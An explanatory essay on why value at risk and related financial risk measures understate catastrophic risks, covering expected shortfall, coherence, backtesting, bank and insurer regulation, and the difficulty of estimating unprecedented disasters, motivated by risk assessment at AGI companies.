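# Why value at risk and other financial risk measures miss catastrophic risks

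## What value at risk is and why it was rejected for catastrophic AI risk

Value at risk (VaR) measures how much money an organisation may lose over a set period, such as a day or a year. It is a single sum with a probability attached. A bank whose one-day VaR is $10 million at 99% expects to lose no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. Large banks began using VaR in the late 1980s to track their trading, and regulators later wrote it into the rules on how much capital banks and insurers must hold. Industrial companies also adopted it.

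In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of AI scientists in a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A company assessing such risks could reasonably start by borrowing techniques from older industries. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed these techniques to find the ones that suit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths or severe disruption of society. They rejected value at risk for two reasons, both of which follow from how it works. The two reasons are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

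### Definition

The starting point is a loss distribution: the possible losses over a period, each with its probability. For a bank's trading portfolio on an ordinary day, most of the probability lies on small losses and small gains (a gain counts as a negative loss). The rare, very large losses make up the tail. To get from this distribution to a VaR, someone has to choose two numbers. The horizon is the period over which losses count, and the confidence level is the probability, such as 99%, that the loss will not exceed the stated amount. VaR is then the smallest amount that losses will not exceed with that probability over that horizon. As a formula:

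VaR<sub>α</sub>(L) = min { ℓ : P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α }

Here L is the loss over the horizon, α is the confidence level and ℓ is an amount of money. The VaR is the loss at which the probabilities, added up from the smallest possible loss, first reach a total of α. The sizes of the losses above that point do not affect the VaR.

Linsmeier and Pearson's *Risk Measurement* (1996), an early introduction to value at risk (VaR), gives the example of an American company that must deliver $15 million in 91 days and will receive £10 million in return. The value of this contract changes daily with exchange rates and interest rates. In the example, there is a 2% chance of losing more than $130,000 by tomorrow, a 1% chance of losing between $110,000 and $130,000, and a 2% chance of losing between $90,000 and $110,000. The chance of losing more than $90,000 is therefore 5%, so the one-day VaR is about $90,000 at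 a 95% confidence level. At 98%, it is $130,000. Because the same contract can have different VaRs, the figure can't be interpreted without its confidence level and horizon.

The choice of probability level is mostly up to the person who designs or uses the system, since Linsmeier and Pearson admit that theory offers little guidance. They found that J.P. Morgan used a 5% chance of a larger loss, while the oil company Mobil used 0.3%.

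Suppose a bank holds investments worth $100 million, and their daily returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. The probability of a loss greater than 2.326 standard deviations is 1%, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.326 × $1 million, or about $2.33 million. With roughly 250 trading days in a year, the bank should expect a larger loss on two or three of them.

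VaR depends heavily on the confidence level and the time horizon. At 95% confidence, the multiplier is 1.645 and the VaR falls to about $1.65 million. For a ten-day horizon, the usual shortcut is to multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which gives about $7.4 million at 99%. The shortcut works if each day's return is independent of the previous day's and the bank doesn't change its portfolio during the ten days. The second condition becomes less plausible as the horizon gets longer.

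VaR estimates the size of loss that separates normal market movements from abnormal ones, not the most a company could lose. Linsmeier and Pearson point out that if a manager's boss asked for that maximum, the only honest answer would be "everything".

### Three ways of computing it

The definition assumes the loss distribution is known, but in practice analysts have to estimate it. They usually begin by reducing the portfolio to a manageable list of market factors, the basic prices and rates on which its value depends. The currency contract above depends on three factors: the pound-dollar exchange rate and the three-month interest rate in each currency. A large company may have several hundred. Methods for estimating the distribution differ after this step.

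The formula method, or variance-covariance method, assumes that the market factors follow a normal distribution. The analyst uses past data to estimate how much each factor varies and how the factors move together, calculates the portfolio's standard deviation, and multiplies it by 2.326 for a 99% confidence level. This calculation produced the $2.33 million figure. The method is fast, but its accuracy depends on how well the normal distribution fits the market factors.

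Historical simulation calculates VaR from past market movements instead of assuming a bell curve. The analyst works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost under the market movements of each day in a past period, say 500 days, and ranks the 500 results from the largest loss down. The 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because the five larger losses make up 1% of the results. The method's weakness is that it leaves out any market movement that did not happen in those 500 days.

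Monte Carlo simulation uses randomly generated scenarios instead of past days. The analyst chooses a statistical model of how the market factors move, and a computer draws thousands of scenarios from it, revalues the portfolio in each, and ranks the results as before. The scenarios can include market movements that have never happened, but how often they appear depends on the model, which analysts generally also fit to past data.

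### From a bank's daily report to a legal standard

VaR developed alongside the market for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Two derivatives with the same face value can carry very different risks, so a bank's managers learned little from adding up face values. The RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a guide for practitioners, credits VaR with giving banks a common measure of loss that they could compare across products and add up over a whole portfolio. J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, had asked for a daily report on the risks of the entire firm. Every afternoon, staff took a snapshot of the bank's trading positions around the world and estimated, at 95% confidence, the most it would lose over the next 24 hours.

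In October 1994, J.P. Morgan released its system to the public as RiskMetrics, hoping to set a market standard, and it largely succeeded. Linsmeier and Pearson cite a survey of derivatives dealers from that year in which 43% already used some form of VaR and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995. In a 1995 survey of American companies outside finance, 29% of respondents used it to judge the risks of their derivatives.

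Bank regulators then adopted VaR too. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, decided to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they must hold against market losses. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) required banks to calculate VaR daily, at a 99% confidence level over a horizon of ten trading days, using at least one year of past data. A bank had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average VaR over the last sixty business days, whichever was higher. For the $100 million portfolio above, that comes to about $22 million if its VaR stayed steady.

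The multiplier of three deserves attention, because banks complained that it was too high and the committee had to defend it. Its defence was a list of weaknesses in VaR models. Market prices have fatter tails than the normal distribution, the past is not always a good guide to the future, and models cannot adequately capture the risk of exceptional events. So the regulators who did most to make VaR official already distrusted it in the tail, and they dealt with their distrust by tripling the number. (The Basel Committee, as it now spells its name, lists the 1996 document as superseded.)

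European insurance law uses a threshold further into the tail. Solvency II, the European Union's directive on the financial soundness of insurers, sets the capital requirement equal to the VaR of an insurer's own funds at 99.5% over one year. Own funds are roughly what the insurer owns minus what it owes. The calculation must cover all quantifiable risks to the insurer, including underwriting, market, credit and operational risk, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the relevant article as published online by EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor. Operational risk includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and risks from strategic decisions. An insurer that holds exactly the required capital should lose more than that in at most one year out of 200.

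All of these rules are meant to ensure that an institution can absorb its own losses, so it makes sense to count only the institution's own money. It also makes some sense to stop at a chosen percentile, since no bank can hold capital against every conceivable loss. Difficulties arise when the measure is applied to a different problem.

### Koessler and Schuett's verdict

Koessler and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote for companies whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI systems that match or exceed humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They define catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, up to and including human extinction.

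Koessler and Schuett started from *Risk management* (IEC 31010:2019), an international standard that describes risk assessment techniques from many fields. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it jointly with the standards body ISO. It covers VaR and expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases beyond the confidence level. Koessler and Schuett added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than a hundred, though the IEC's list already included most of the popular ones.

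They then cut the list down with four tests. Two of them concern the reliability of people at routine tasks and the reliability of hardware, and have no bearing on financial measures. The two that matter here are:

- A technique must apply to societal risks, meaning risks of harm to the public, because a catastrophe affects society as a whole and not just the organisation that causes it.
- A technique must not neglect tail risks, because experts generally regard an AI catastrophe as an event of low probability and very high impact.

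Ten techniques passed, including scenario analysis and the structured polling of experts. Of the popular techniques that Koessler and Schuett list in an appendix as excluded, only VaR failed both tests. Expected shortfall failed only the first. They accept that it deals with the largest losses, but exclude it because those losses are still financial. Business impact analysis, which identifies the processes whose interruption would harm an organisation most, was excluded for the same reason. S-curves, which plot how severe the consequences of a risk may be against how probable each level of severity is, failed only the second test.

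In the first objection, Koessler and Schuett write that VaR, expected shortfall and business impact analysis do not include risks to "the organization's environment for their own sake". "Environment" here means everything outside the organisation, including customers, strangers, other companies and governments as well as nature. They use the word this way elsewhere too. When they explain scenario analysis, their example of a fact about a company's environment is how competitive the market for AGI will be in two years. When they discuss the limits of their own work, they mention both the risks that AGI companies face themselves and those to which they expose their environment.

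A company's VaR can include harm to outsiders if that harm costs the company money, through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. VaR then measures the company's loss rather than the injury itself, and it omits injuries that cost the company nothing.

Koessler and Schuett give each of these verdicts only a line or two in a table, so the verdicts are better read as pointers than as full arguments, and not all are equally convincing. The one on S-curves is hard to follow, since a graph of a whole distribution includes the tail, even if the tail is hard to see. The objection that VaR is limited to financial risks holds for VaR as people use it, but not for the formula. L doesn't have to be a sum of money, or a loss to one company. It could be the number of deaths in a country in a year. VaR is tied to the firm's own losses because of the purpose for which banks and their regulators adopted it.

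The objection about low probabilities follows more directly from the mathematics, because a percentile doesn't measure the size of the losses beyond it. Regulators can choose a more extreme percentile, as Solvency II does. But Koessler and Schuett also note that VaR calculations for the tail are often unstable, so the result becomes less reliable as the percentile becomes more extreme.

### Two faults, two repairs

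The two objections, then, concern two different steps. Before anyone can compute a VaR, they must decide what counts as a loss. Only then do they reduce the resulting distribution to a number, and the percentile comes in at this second step. An illustration with invented figures keeps the steps apart. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion runs a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that would wipe it out and cost everyone else $990 billion. In a year without an accident nobody loses anything. (Putting a price on the harm to the public is itself a simplification, since a catastrophe of this kind would include deaths.)

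| Measure at 99% over one year | Only the company's losses count | Everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | $0 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall | $5 billion | $500 billion |

Both VaRs are zero at the 99% level because there is a 99.5% chance of a year without an accident. They are also zero at the 99.5% level that European insurers use. At 99.9%, they are $10 billion and $1,000 billion, but a VaR at that level would still leave out an accident with a one in 2,000 chance.

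Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes, weighted by probability. The accident has a 0.5% probability, so it makes up half of that 1%. The other half is a year without loss, so the expected shortfall is half the loss from the accident.

Moving down the table corrects the problem with the percentile, and moving right corrects the definition of loss. Both corrections are needed. A regulator could count every loss to the public and still get a VaR of zero. A company could replace VaR with expected shortfall, as many critics of the percentile would advise, and report $5 billion for a risk that is a hundred times as large when other people's losses are included.

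## What a percentile cut-off hides and what expected shortfall restores

A VaR of zero, like the AI company's above, would make a careful reader suspicious. But most organisations also have ordinary losses, so their VaR is a plausible positive sum that gives no sign of larger ones.

### Two projects with the same VaR

Two hypothetical projects each lose $1 million in 10% of years. In a further 0.4% of years, project A loses $100 million and project B loses $100 billion. Neither loses anything in the other 89.6% of years.

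At the 99.5% level that European insurers use, both projects have a one-year VaR of $1 million, because each loses $1 million or less in 99.6% of years. If project B's disaster cost $100 trillion, its VaR would still be $1 million.

Expected shortfall (ES) at the same level averages losses over the worst 0.5% of years, so it does include the disaster. Disaster years make up 0.4 percentage points of that 0.5%, and years with a $1 million loss make up the remaining 0.1. For project A, ES is (0.4 × $100 million + 0.1 × $1 million) / 0.5, or about $80 million. For project B, the same calculation gives about $80 billion.

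| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 10% of years | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a further 0.4% of years | $100 million | $100 billion |
| Long-run average loss per year | $0.5 million | $400 million |
| One-year VaR at 99.5% | $1 million | $1 million |
| One-year ES at 99.5% | $80 million | $80 billion |

Project B's average loss per year is 400 times its VaR, even though VaR is supposed to describe an unusually bad year.

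Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, trace the problem to what VaR measures, which is the *minimum* loss in a portfolio's worst cases. They found it strange that this was what financial risk managers most often asked about. Expected shortfall instead measures the *average* loss in those cases.

A higher confidence level, such as 99.7%, would capture this disaster but still miss a rarer one, as with the AI company. Choosing 99.7% because the disaster has a 0.4% chance also requires the analyst to know about the disaster already.

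### The effect of a short horizon

A one-year VaR at 99.5% leaves out an event with a 0.4% chance each year, however often the company recalculates the figure. Over 50 years, though, the chance that the event happens at least once is 1 − 0.996<sup>50</sup>, or about 18%, if the yearly chance stays the same and the years are independent. A company that ran project B for 50 years could therefore publish a VaR of $1 million every year while facing about an 18% chance of a $100 billion loss over the whole period.

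VaR can change at horizons much shorter than 50 years. Over two years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.8%, which is more than 0.5%, so the two-year VaR at 99.5% is $100 million for project A and $100 billion for project B. The square-root shortcut would give $1.4 million for both.

Something similar happens when many companies take the same risk. Suppose ten companies each run a copy of project A and their disasters are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 3.9%. Each company has a VaR of $1 million, so a supervisor who added up their reports would get $10 million. But the VaR of all ten projects combined is just over $100 million.

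A one-year horizon suits an insurer and its supervisor because the insurer can raise new capital after a bad year and the supervisor will check again in twelve months. It is much less suitable for catastrophes, because the public can't restore what it has lost before the next report is due.

### Why VaR can penalise diversification

The ten companies show that VaRs don't always add up sensibly. The standard illustration uses bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell. Suppose two borrowers each have an independent 4% chance of failing to repay, and an investor loses $100 on each bond they hold if its borrower fails to repay.

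One bond has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% VaR is zero. For a portfolio with one bond from each borrower, the chance of no loss is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. This is below 95%, so the portfolio's VaR is $100. A portfolio of two bonds from the same borrower would have a 96% chance of no loss and a VaR of zero.

| Holding | Chance of losing $200 | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0% | $0 | $80 |
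| One bond from each borrower | 0.16% | $100 | $103 |
| Two bonds from the same borrower | 4% | $0 | $160 |

VaR shows no risk for an investor who lent everything to one borrower, but some risk for an investor who spread the money across many borrowers. Expected shortfall shows more risk for the investor with a single borrower.

VaR is partly right here, because an investor with bonds from two borrowers has about an 8% chance of losing something, compared with 4% for an investor with bonds from only one. But VaR does not reflect that spreading the money cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%.

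Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, gave a general account of what is wrong. They set out four properties, or axioms, that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". In the version that Acerbi and Tasche use, with L for a loss and ρ(L) for its measured risk, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: a position that can never lose money has no positive risk. If L ≤ 0 in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ 0.
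- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub>) ≤ ρ(L<sub>1</sub>) + ρ(L<sub>2</sub>).
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk. For any h > 0, ρ(hL) = hρ(L).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain sum of cash, a, lowers the risk by that sum, so ρ(L − a) = ρ(L) − a.

VaR breaks subadditivity, since $100 is more than $0 + $0. It satisfies the other three.

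Acerbi and Tasche explain that without subadditivity, a bank supervisor can't be confident that the whole bank holds enough capital, even if each branch holds enough for its own risk. They refuse to call VaR a measure of risk at all, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer.

That claim is stronger than the evidence requires, because VaR often satisfies the axiom. When returns follow a normal distribution, VaR at the usual confidence levels never breaks it. Even for the two bonds, the problem disappears at 97%, where the VaR is $100 for each bond and $100 for the two together. The trouble arises when a large loss is slightly too unlikely to count on its own, which is true of catastrophes but rarely of ordinary market movements.

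### Defining expected shortfall

"The average loss in the worst cases" is clear enough until one has to decide exactly which cases to include. With α as the confidence level, the formal definition is:

ES<sub>α</sub>(L) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>1</sup> VaR<sub>u</sub>(L) du

Expected shortfall is the average of the VaRs at all confidence levels from α to 100%. Project A's VaR is $1 million at levels from 99.5% to 99.6% and $100 million at every higher level, so its expected shortfall is the same $80 million as before.

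Averaging all the losses at least as large as the VaR gives the same answer as expected shortfall if the distribution is smooth, like the normal. The two differ for project A, because a loss of $1 million or more happens in 10.4% of years, far more than the worst 0.5% that expected shortfall averages over. The average over those 10.4% of years is only $4.8 million.

The simpler version can also break subadditivity. The 95% VaR of a single bond is zero, so the average covers every outcome and comes to $4. For one bond from each borrower, the average is $102, more than the $8 total for the two bonds measured separately. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) showed in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the definition above avoids this problem for any distribution with a finite average loss. The measure "splits the atom", in the words of *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, by counting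 only as much of the probability of a loss equal to the VaR as it needs to fill the tail.

A simulation can illustrate why expected shortfall is subadditive. Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 years for the two bonds and picks out the portfolio's 50 worst years. Each bond's total loss in those years cannot exceed its total loss in its own 50 worst years. The portfolio's average loss over its 50 worst years is therefore at most the sum of the two bonds' average losses over their own 50 worst years.

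Another route to the same quantity comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who use the name conditional value at risk (CVaR). Their approach allows an investor to find the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall and calculate its VaR at the same time. It rests on this formula:

CVaR<sub>α</sub>(L) = min<sub>η</sub> { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

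It can be read as a company choosing a reserve, η, and paying for it in full, plus a penalty on the average loss that the reserve does not cover. At 99.5%, the penalty is 200 times that average. For project A, the total cost is $100 million with no reserve, and also $100 million with a reserve of $100 million, which covers every loss. The total is lowest with a reserve of $1 million, which is the VaR. That lowest total, $80 million, is the expected shortfall.

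Acerbi and Tasche proved that the two definitions always agree. They also showed that expected shortfall changes gradually with the confidence level. This is useful because, as Linsmeier and Pearson admitted, theory gives little help in choosing that level. For project A, moving from 99.6% to 99.61% raises the VaR from $1 million to $100 million. By contrast, expected shortfall rises from about $67 million at 99.4% to $80 million at 99.5% and $100 million at 99.6%.

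Expected shortfall, however, is an average, so it can be the same for risks with very different worst losses. A 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion and a 0.004% chance of losing $10 trillion both have a 99.5% expected shortfall of $80 billion. The figure does not reflect the view that the second risk is worse because nobody could recover from it.

### Can anyone check an expected shortfall?

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with the losses that followed. For VaR, this mostly means counting the days when losses exceeded the forecast. With a one-day 99% VaR, that should happen on about 1% of days, so a bank with 20 such days in a year has a bad model. Counting doesn't work for expected shortfall, because the size of each loss matters and there are few large losses to average.

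Statisticians raised a more basic objection. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, asked how to judge a single-number forecast. One way is to choose a scoring function, which sets a penalty based on the forecast and the actual outcome. A quantity is "elicitable" if, under some scoring function, only its true value gives the lowest expected penalty.

The average and VaR are both elicitable. For the average, the penalty can be the square of the error. For a 99% VaR, it can be 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one cent for every dollar by which the loss falls short. A forecaster then minimizes the expected penalty by naming the amount that losses have a 1% chance of exceeding.

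Expected shortfall isn't elicitable. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, explain that Gneiting proved this with a condition that every elicitable quantity must meet: if two distributions share the same value, any mixture of them must have that value too. The bond from earlier makes a counterexample:

1. A certain loss of $80 has a 95% expected shortfall of $80.
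2. The bond, with its 4% chance of losing $100, also has a 95% expected shortfall of $80.
3. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two an investor gets. The worst 5% of outcomes then consists of 2% with a loss of $100 and 3% with a loss of $80, so the expected shortfall is $88.
4. If a scoring function made $80 the best forecast for each loss on its own, $80 would also be the best forecast for the coin toss, because the expected penalty there is just the average of the two. But the right answer is $88, so no such scoring function exists.

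Some authors took this as a reason to keep VaR. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that, without a scoring function, nobody can backtest expected shortfall by comparing forecast errors.

Gneiting himself co-wrote the reply a year later. In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) describe scoring functions that work for the two measures as a pair. Emmer and colleagues had already given the intuition: once the VaR is fixed, expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond it (for a smooth distribution), and averages are elicitable. A forecaster who states both numbers can therefore be scored on both. Davis, in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014, since revised), concluded that the argument against expected shortfall "has now fallen by the wayside".

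Fissler and colleagues also point out that elicitability matters for deciding which of two models is better, but not for the traditional backtest, which checks whether a model is correct. They argue that supervisors should compare models more often. In a simulation, they generated 250 daily returns 10,000 times. One model accounted for daily shifts in the average return, while a cruder one used only the long-run distribution. When the bank used the better model, all the tests gave similar results, and the model passed in 87% to 94% of runs. When the bank used the cruder model, it still passed the traditional tests even though a better standard model was available.

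This settles the theoretical objection, but a scoring function can only test forecasts against observed outcomes. A bank collects about 250 daily results each year, but it would take 250 years to collect as many yearly results. Even then, there is a 37% chance that an event with a 0.4% yearly chance would never have occurred. If it had not occurred, a forecaster who had left it out would have a better score than one who had included it. VaR is no easier to check for events this rare, since losses should exceed a one-year 99.5% VaR only once in 200 years on average.

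Some workarounds bring the percentile problem back. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests VaR at several confidence levels at once, on the grounds that an average of several VaRs approximates expected shortfall. The approximation is reasonable for a smooth distribution, but it fails for project A, where the average of the VaRs at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% is $1 million and the 97.5% expected shortfall is $16.8 million.

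### The probabilities still have to come from somewhere

Expected shortfall, like VaR, is calculated from whatever loss distribution the analyst supplies. If the analyst puts the chance of project B's disaster at 0.04% instead of 0.4%, the project's 99.5% expected shortfall falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. If the analyst doesn't think of the disaster, expected shortfall falls to $1 million, the same as the VaR.

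With historical simulation over 500 days, the 99% expected shortfall is the average of the five largest losses, so, like VaR, it omits unprecedented disasters.

Expected shortfall is more sensitive to such errors than VaR is. Project B's VaR stays at $1 million whether the chance of disaster is 0.4%, 0.04% or zero, but it looks stable only because it leaves out the uncertain part of the distribution. Expected shortfall ranges from $1 million to $80 billion across those probabilities, so the reader can at least see how much the result depends on one doubtful estimate. Expected shortfall also requires a finite average loss, which some heavy-tailed distributions don't have.

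### From VaR to expected shortfall in bank regulation

The Basel Committee eventually accepted the case against the percentile. Its market risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% for banks that calculate capital with their own models. The committee published the rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019.

Calculating expected shortfall at 97.5% rather than 99% keeps it close to the 99% VaR in ordinary conditions. For the $100 million portfolio with normally distributed returns, the one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million and the 97.5% expected shortfall is $2.34 million. The two diverge only when the tail is fatter than that of a normal distribution. For project A, the 99% VaR is $1 million and the 97.5% expected shortfall is almost 17 times as much.

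Under the rules, supervisors still use VaR to backtest banks' models. They check a model mainly by counting how often losses exceed a percentile, even though the bank calculates its capital from the average loss in the tail.

Wang and Zitikis (2020) concluded from the change in regulation that expected shortfall was now the most important risk measure in banking. Six years later, this looks premature. Several large jurisdictions have delayed or softened the rules:

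- In the European Union, the rest of the Basel III package has applied since January 2025, but the European Commission had already postponed the market risk rules by two years. In June 2026, it adopted temporary adjustments for three years from January 2027, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*. They include a multiplier to offset the increase in capital for banks that would otherwise lose out. The European Parliament and the Council had up to six months to object. The Commission also planned to start work on permanent changes later in 2026, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*.
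- The United States had not approved its own version by June 2026, as Finance.ua reported in *Євросоюз відтермінував посилення вимог до капіталу банків*. By September, market risk specialists were saying that small differences in the American rules would add up to a stronger incentive for banks to use their own models.
- In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority was finding it hard to follow the American changes, according to Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*.

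Even where the rules are in force, a bank can avoid expected shortfall altogether by choosing the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the formulas and weights. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under FRTB, both did so, as Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. The European relief had done little to encourage banks to use their own models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. In November, risk managers expected further reforms along American lines to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly, and for a limited number of trading desks, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*.

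Theorists largely agree that expected shortfall is a better measure than VaR, but regulators have put it into practice slowly, and many banks may never use it to set their capital. European insurers still use VaR.

### VaR with stress tests

Defenders of VaR can reply that it was only meant to describe normal conditions, where data are plentiful and a supervisor can check the forecasts. On this view, probabilities beyond the cut-off are too uncertain to be worth averaging, and an expected shortfall would make guesses look precise. The right tool there is a stress test, which calculates the loss from a particular hypothetical disaster. The Basel Committee's 1996 rules required banks that used their own VaR models to run stress tests as well.

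This is a good defence of VaR as one part of a larger system. A stress test of project B would show the $100 billion loss without anyone having to decide whether its probability was 0.4% or 0.04%. One rule of thumb among risk managers treats losses of up to three times VaR as routine and uses stress tests for losses of three to ten times VaR. If a foreseeable event could cost more than ten times VaR, the company should insure against it, hedge it or change its plans. Project A's disaster would cost 100 times its VaR and project B's 100,000 times, so both projects would fail this test.

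However, this defence depends on someone acting on the stress test. The 1996 capital formula did not include stress test results, so a bank could find that it could suffer a ruinous loss and still hold the same capital as before, unless its managers or supervisor stepped in.

A stress test without probabilities also can't show which disasters deserve the most attention. A company that imagines hundreds of ruinous events has to rank them, which requires at least a rough judgement of how likely each one is. Artzner and colleagues showed that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure of risk, including expected shortfall. Their scenarios are sets of probabilities, and the measure is the largest average loss across them. An analyst who can't decide whether the probability of a disaster is 0.4% or 0.04% can calculate the average loss for both and use the larger.

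Anyone who defends VaR as a measure for normal conditions, with stress tests covering the rest, also concedes that a company learns about catastrophes only from the stress tests. Koessler and Schuett likewise rejected VaR but kept scenario analysis in their review. What the company learns then depends on which scenarios people think to test, and they often begin with disasters that have already happened.

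## Why past losses cannot give the odds of an unprecedented disaster

Analysts estimate most of their probabilities from past losses, which works well for losses that recur every month. If a disaster has never happened, past records only set an upper limit on its probability, and that limit falls slowly as the records get longer.

Suppose a disaster has the same probability, p, every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the more surprising a long quiet run becomes. A common way to set the limit is to find the p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance:

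(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a disaster has not happened in n years, we can be 95% confident that its annual probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It therefore takes about 600 years without a disaster to show that the risk is below 0.5% a year, the cutoff used in European insurers' VaR. Fifty such years show only that the risk is below about 6% a year, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million years.

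The limit is only an upper bound, and the true probability could be far lower. The limit is also valid only if p stays the same throughout. A company that changes its product substantially every year can't use the old product's years without a disaster as evidence that the new one is safe.

Sixty companies could collect 600 company-years of experience in a decade, but the larger total helps only if their disasters are independent. If all sixty rely on one supplier whose failure would hit them together, they have ten years of evidence about that failure, and the upper limit on its annual probability is about 26%.

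### Disasters that leave no witnesses

A disaster that kills everyone can never appear in historical records. This problem came up in physics when people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by converting it into an exotic substance called strange matter. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

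*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a gap in this argument that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005. Even in a universe where planets often met this fate, anyone studying the question would live on a planet that had survived by luck, and would see much the same evidence as people in a safe universe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. By then the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

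Near misses can also fail to show up in financial data. According to Informa Connect, market volatility was normal during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and in 1983, when the Soviet Union came close to launching its missiles over a false alarm. Investors didn't know about the false alarm, so a risk model fitted to prices from that year would not reflect the danger.

### Models fitted to ordinary days

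Banks have thousands of days of data, but nearly all of those days were ordinary. Danielsson points out in *When risk models hallucinate* that analysts cannot observe risk directly, as they can a price, so they have to infer it from past prices with a model. They fit the model to everyday fluctuations and then use it to estimate the probability of extremes, for which they have little data. The model still produces a figure, which is why Danielsson compares it to a chatbot that makes up an answer.

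VoxEU's *Here be dragons* (2017) gives an example using daily data since 1928 on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The standard deviation of the daily returns was 1.1%. If returns followed a normal distribution, an investor with $1,000 in the index would lose about $45 on the worst day in a thousand years. On 19 October 1987, the loss was $229, or about 21 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a day is less than one in 10<sup>90</sup>.

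Even models that avoid this mistake disagree with each other. In *Blame the models*, Danielsson (2008) found that the most common risk models gave very inconsistent forecasts of VaR, which he considers perhaps the easiest thing to model. In *Model risk of risk models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found that the models agree in calm periods but diverge when markets are in distress, which is when people most need them.

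*The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (Danielsson, 2024) argues that a crisis is a different process from normal trading. On about 999 days in a thousand, banks try to make a profit. On the remaining day they try to survive, so they hoard cash and sell whatever they can, even at a large loss. Data from the 999 days contain no information about how banks behave on the other one. Each crisis also changes how banks behave afterwards, so data from before it are a poor guide to the next calm period. Danielsson considers both VaR at 99% and expected shortfall at 97.5% uninformative about crises, because they concern the worst day in a hundred and the worst in forty, which are far more common than crisis days.

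The "one in a thousand" is a rough figure. Danielsson cites a database in which a typical developed country has a banking crisis every 43 years, so the figure implies that the acute phase lasts about 16 days. But the database weakens his claim that nobody can forecast the likelihood of a crisis. Daily prices may not show how often crises happen, but a history of crises in many countries gives at least a rough average. There is no such history for a disaster that has never happened anywhere.

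### Extreme value theory

Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of losses larger than any on record. The analyst chooses a high threshold, keeps only the losses above it, fits a curve to them and extends the curve to larger losses. The curve is chosen from a family called the generalised Pareto distributions because, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a curve in this family.

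The simplest heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (θ / x)<sup>a</sup>, for x ≥ θ

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index, which sets how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely if a is 2, but only ten times less likely if a is 1.

Small differences in the tail index a therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing more than $10 million, and its losses above that amount have a Pareto tail. Its chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is one in 20 million if a is 3, but one in 2,000 if a is 1.

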